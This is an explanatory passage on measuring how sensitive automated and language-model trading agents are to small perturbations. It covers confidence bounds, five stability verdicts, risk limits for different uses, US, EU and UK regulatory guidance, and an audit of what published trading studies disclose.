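A single missed sale can cause this. In a clean run, the agent sells after its account has fallen 12% from its peak. In the perturbed run it stays fully invested for one more day, and the stock falls another 8%. The drawdown becomes

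1 − 0.88 × 0.92 ≈ 19%

One changed decision in 120 is a disagreement of only 0.8%.

The tester should next replay the days when the bad runs separated from the others. If the missed sales happened close to a threshold, the designer could set separate thresholds for buying and selling, or add a hard limit outside the model. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically exiting every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60% of that improvement came from avoiding forced closures.

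A control such as a protective order also needs testing. During one 48-hour period on one trading platform, a software error left 24 of 35 newly opened positions without the protective order. After any repair, the tester should retest on dates not used before, because the designer may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

### When no action changes

If an agent's action never changes in n independent trials, the true rate of change could still be above zero. A rate of p would produce no changes with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

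p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a change | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Eight matching runs are therefore weak evidence of repeatability. Khatchadourian uses a two-sided interval for this case and concludes that the true matching rate could be as low as 63%. If one of n trials shows a change, and n is large, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n. With two changes, it is about 6.3/n.

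The trials must be independent and must represent the decisions the agent will face, so 300 repeats of one day don't count as 300 trials. Even a bound of 1% allows two or three changed decisions in a year with 250 decisions.

The same rule applies when the action must change. An agent that correctly sells in all 60 cases could still have a failure rate of up to about 5%, which may be too high if one failure can empty the account.

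### Five verdicts

The limits determine whether the owner should use the agent. A verdict describes what kind of sensitivity the agent has, so the designer knows what to fix.

| Verdict | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Stable | Unchanged runs nearly always match, every limit passes an equivalence test, and the agent reacts when it must |
| Bounded noise | Unchanged runs often disagree, but the position gap closes or levels off |
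| Fragile near thresholds | Most changes happen within about two standard deviations of a threshold, and together they break a limit |
| Chaotic | With the same prices and random draws, gaps of several different sizes grow at about the same rate until they reach the system's bounds |
| Unresponsive | The agent fails to act in cases where its instructions require a change |

The tester should check for unresponsiveness first, because an unresponsive agent can look stable. The tester should call an agent fragile only if its sensitivity exceeds the limit, since even a sound threshold rule sometimes changes its decision after a small perturbation. Calling an agent chaotic requires the most evidence, and a single pair of runs isn't enough.

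Bounded noise is not always acceptable. An agent that picks at random between two equally good coins may stay within every limit, but one that sometimes sells for no reason may break the loss limit even though its runs soon hold the same positions again. An agent can also need different verdicts for different inputs, for example if it ignores volatility but overreacts when a price crosses a round number.

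If the confidence interval crosses a limit, the agent hasn't passed, but the tester hasn't shown that it is unstable either. The owner can keep the agent out of live trading or, if the plan allowed for it and adjusted the error rates for the extra analysis, pay for more days of testing.

### Limits for different uses

The cost of a mistake depends on what the owner plans to use the agent for. The limits in this table are invented to show how the requirements might tighten.

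| | Research backtest | Small account | Large fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess disagreement | Below 10 points | Below 5 points | Below 1 point |
| Average position gap | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
| Added drawdown in the worst 5% of runs | Report only | Below 3 points | Below 1 point |
| Time for a gap to close | Report only | 20 days | 5 days |
| Failures when the action must change | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |

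A backtest risks no money, so a researcher can accept more variation than in live trading, as long as it is small compared with the claimed result. The researcher should report the variation even when no limit applies, because someone may later trade with the method.

The owner of a small account can usually stop the agent at once and sell without moving the price. A 1% drawdown is $100 on a $10,000 account, but $10 million on a $1 billion fund. The fund's own orders can also move prices, so its closed-loop tests need a simulator that models this effect. To satisfy the last row, the fund would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, while the researcher would need 60.

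A control that protects a small account can be dangerous for a large one. An automatic exit limits a small owner's loss with little effect on anyone else, but in Wang and Saxena's simulations, forced selling by many similar agents made crashes much worse. A fund may also have to explain individual trades to clients or examiners, so it needs a limit on failed replays and complete records of what the agent read.

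### What regulators require

There seems to be no accepted numerical standard for how sensitive a trading agent may be. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, as adopted, requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to keep the test environment separate from live trading. Firms must check that an algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. They must also run stress tests at twice their highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These stress tests check whether the system can handle heavy traffic, so an algorithm could pass them and still reverse its trades after a one-cent change in price.

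*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies in April 2026, replaced American bank regulators' 2011 guidance. It recommends validating a model before its first use, comparing its output with real outcomes and monitoring it afterwards. It also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data or methods, which is relevant when many agents use the same language model. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds. The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

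It also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore language-model traders. It covers other AI models, but it is unclear whether a reinforcement-learning policy that trades without human approval counts as agentic. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of such systems.

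The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework that covers generative and agentic AI systems. The title is the US government's new term for AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework covers banks' market activities and describes four levels of risk, based on a system's autonomy and the consequences of failure. It doesn't require a scoring formula or set fixed controls for each level.

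The OCC also recognises in its framework that a single validation may not be enough when a system's outputs vary or its model and prompts change, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). This supports repeated testing, but the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

The Bank of England's model-risk principles for banks, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. They too leave the choice of tests and limits largely to each bank.

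### What published studies disclose

Researchers often leave out information that a reader would need to apply any sensitivity limit. Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies of language models in trading and related tasks in *Beyond Agent Architecture* (June 2026) and graded what each study disclosed. Their grades for the individual studies add up as follows.

| Information | Full | Partial | Not found |
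|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of training and test periods, or controls against using future data | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Evaluation on data kept separate from development | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Trading costs or turnover | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| When orders are executed | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Code, prompts, data or other materials | 7 | 11 | 12 |

None of the 30 studies received full marks for trading costs. If a study leaves these costs out, a reader can't tell how much money a changed action loses. Yao and Zheng tested a simple trading rule on ten American stocks. It returned 147% without costs, 131% with a cost of 0.10% per trade and 108% with a cost of 0.25%. Buying and holding returned 120%, so the rule did better at the lower cost and worse at the higher one, though both costs are plausible.

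The audit's sample doesn't include every relevant study, and the second author checked the first author's grades instead of grading independently. The audit also didn't grade whether studies reported random seeds or repeated runs, so it can't show how many tested their agents' stability. Yao and Zheng include seeds or a policy on retries in their proposed reporting checklist, but they don't suggest an acceptable level of variation.

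Khatchadourian proposes numerical limits, though for financial compliance tasks. When an alert calls for escalation to a human, he requires repeated runs to reach the same decision at least 95% of the time. He also requires that no perturbation lower agreement by 10 points or more. In a pilot, restarting the most advanced models lowered agreement by about 12 points with the input unchanged. They would have failed the second requirement, though the pilot's ten cases are too few to be sure.

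His main test has the same problem. It includes only 15 alerts that call for escalation, and an agent must repeat its decision on all 15 to pass, because 14 would be only 93%. An agent with a true rate of 90% would pass 21% of the time. Only Qwen2.5 averaged above 95% across all three tasks. It mostly gave the same answer whatever the case, so "unresponsive" is the most fitting of the five verdicts.
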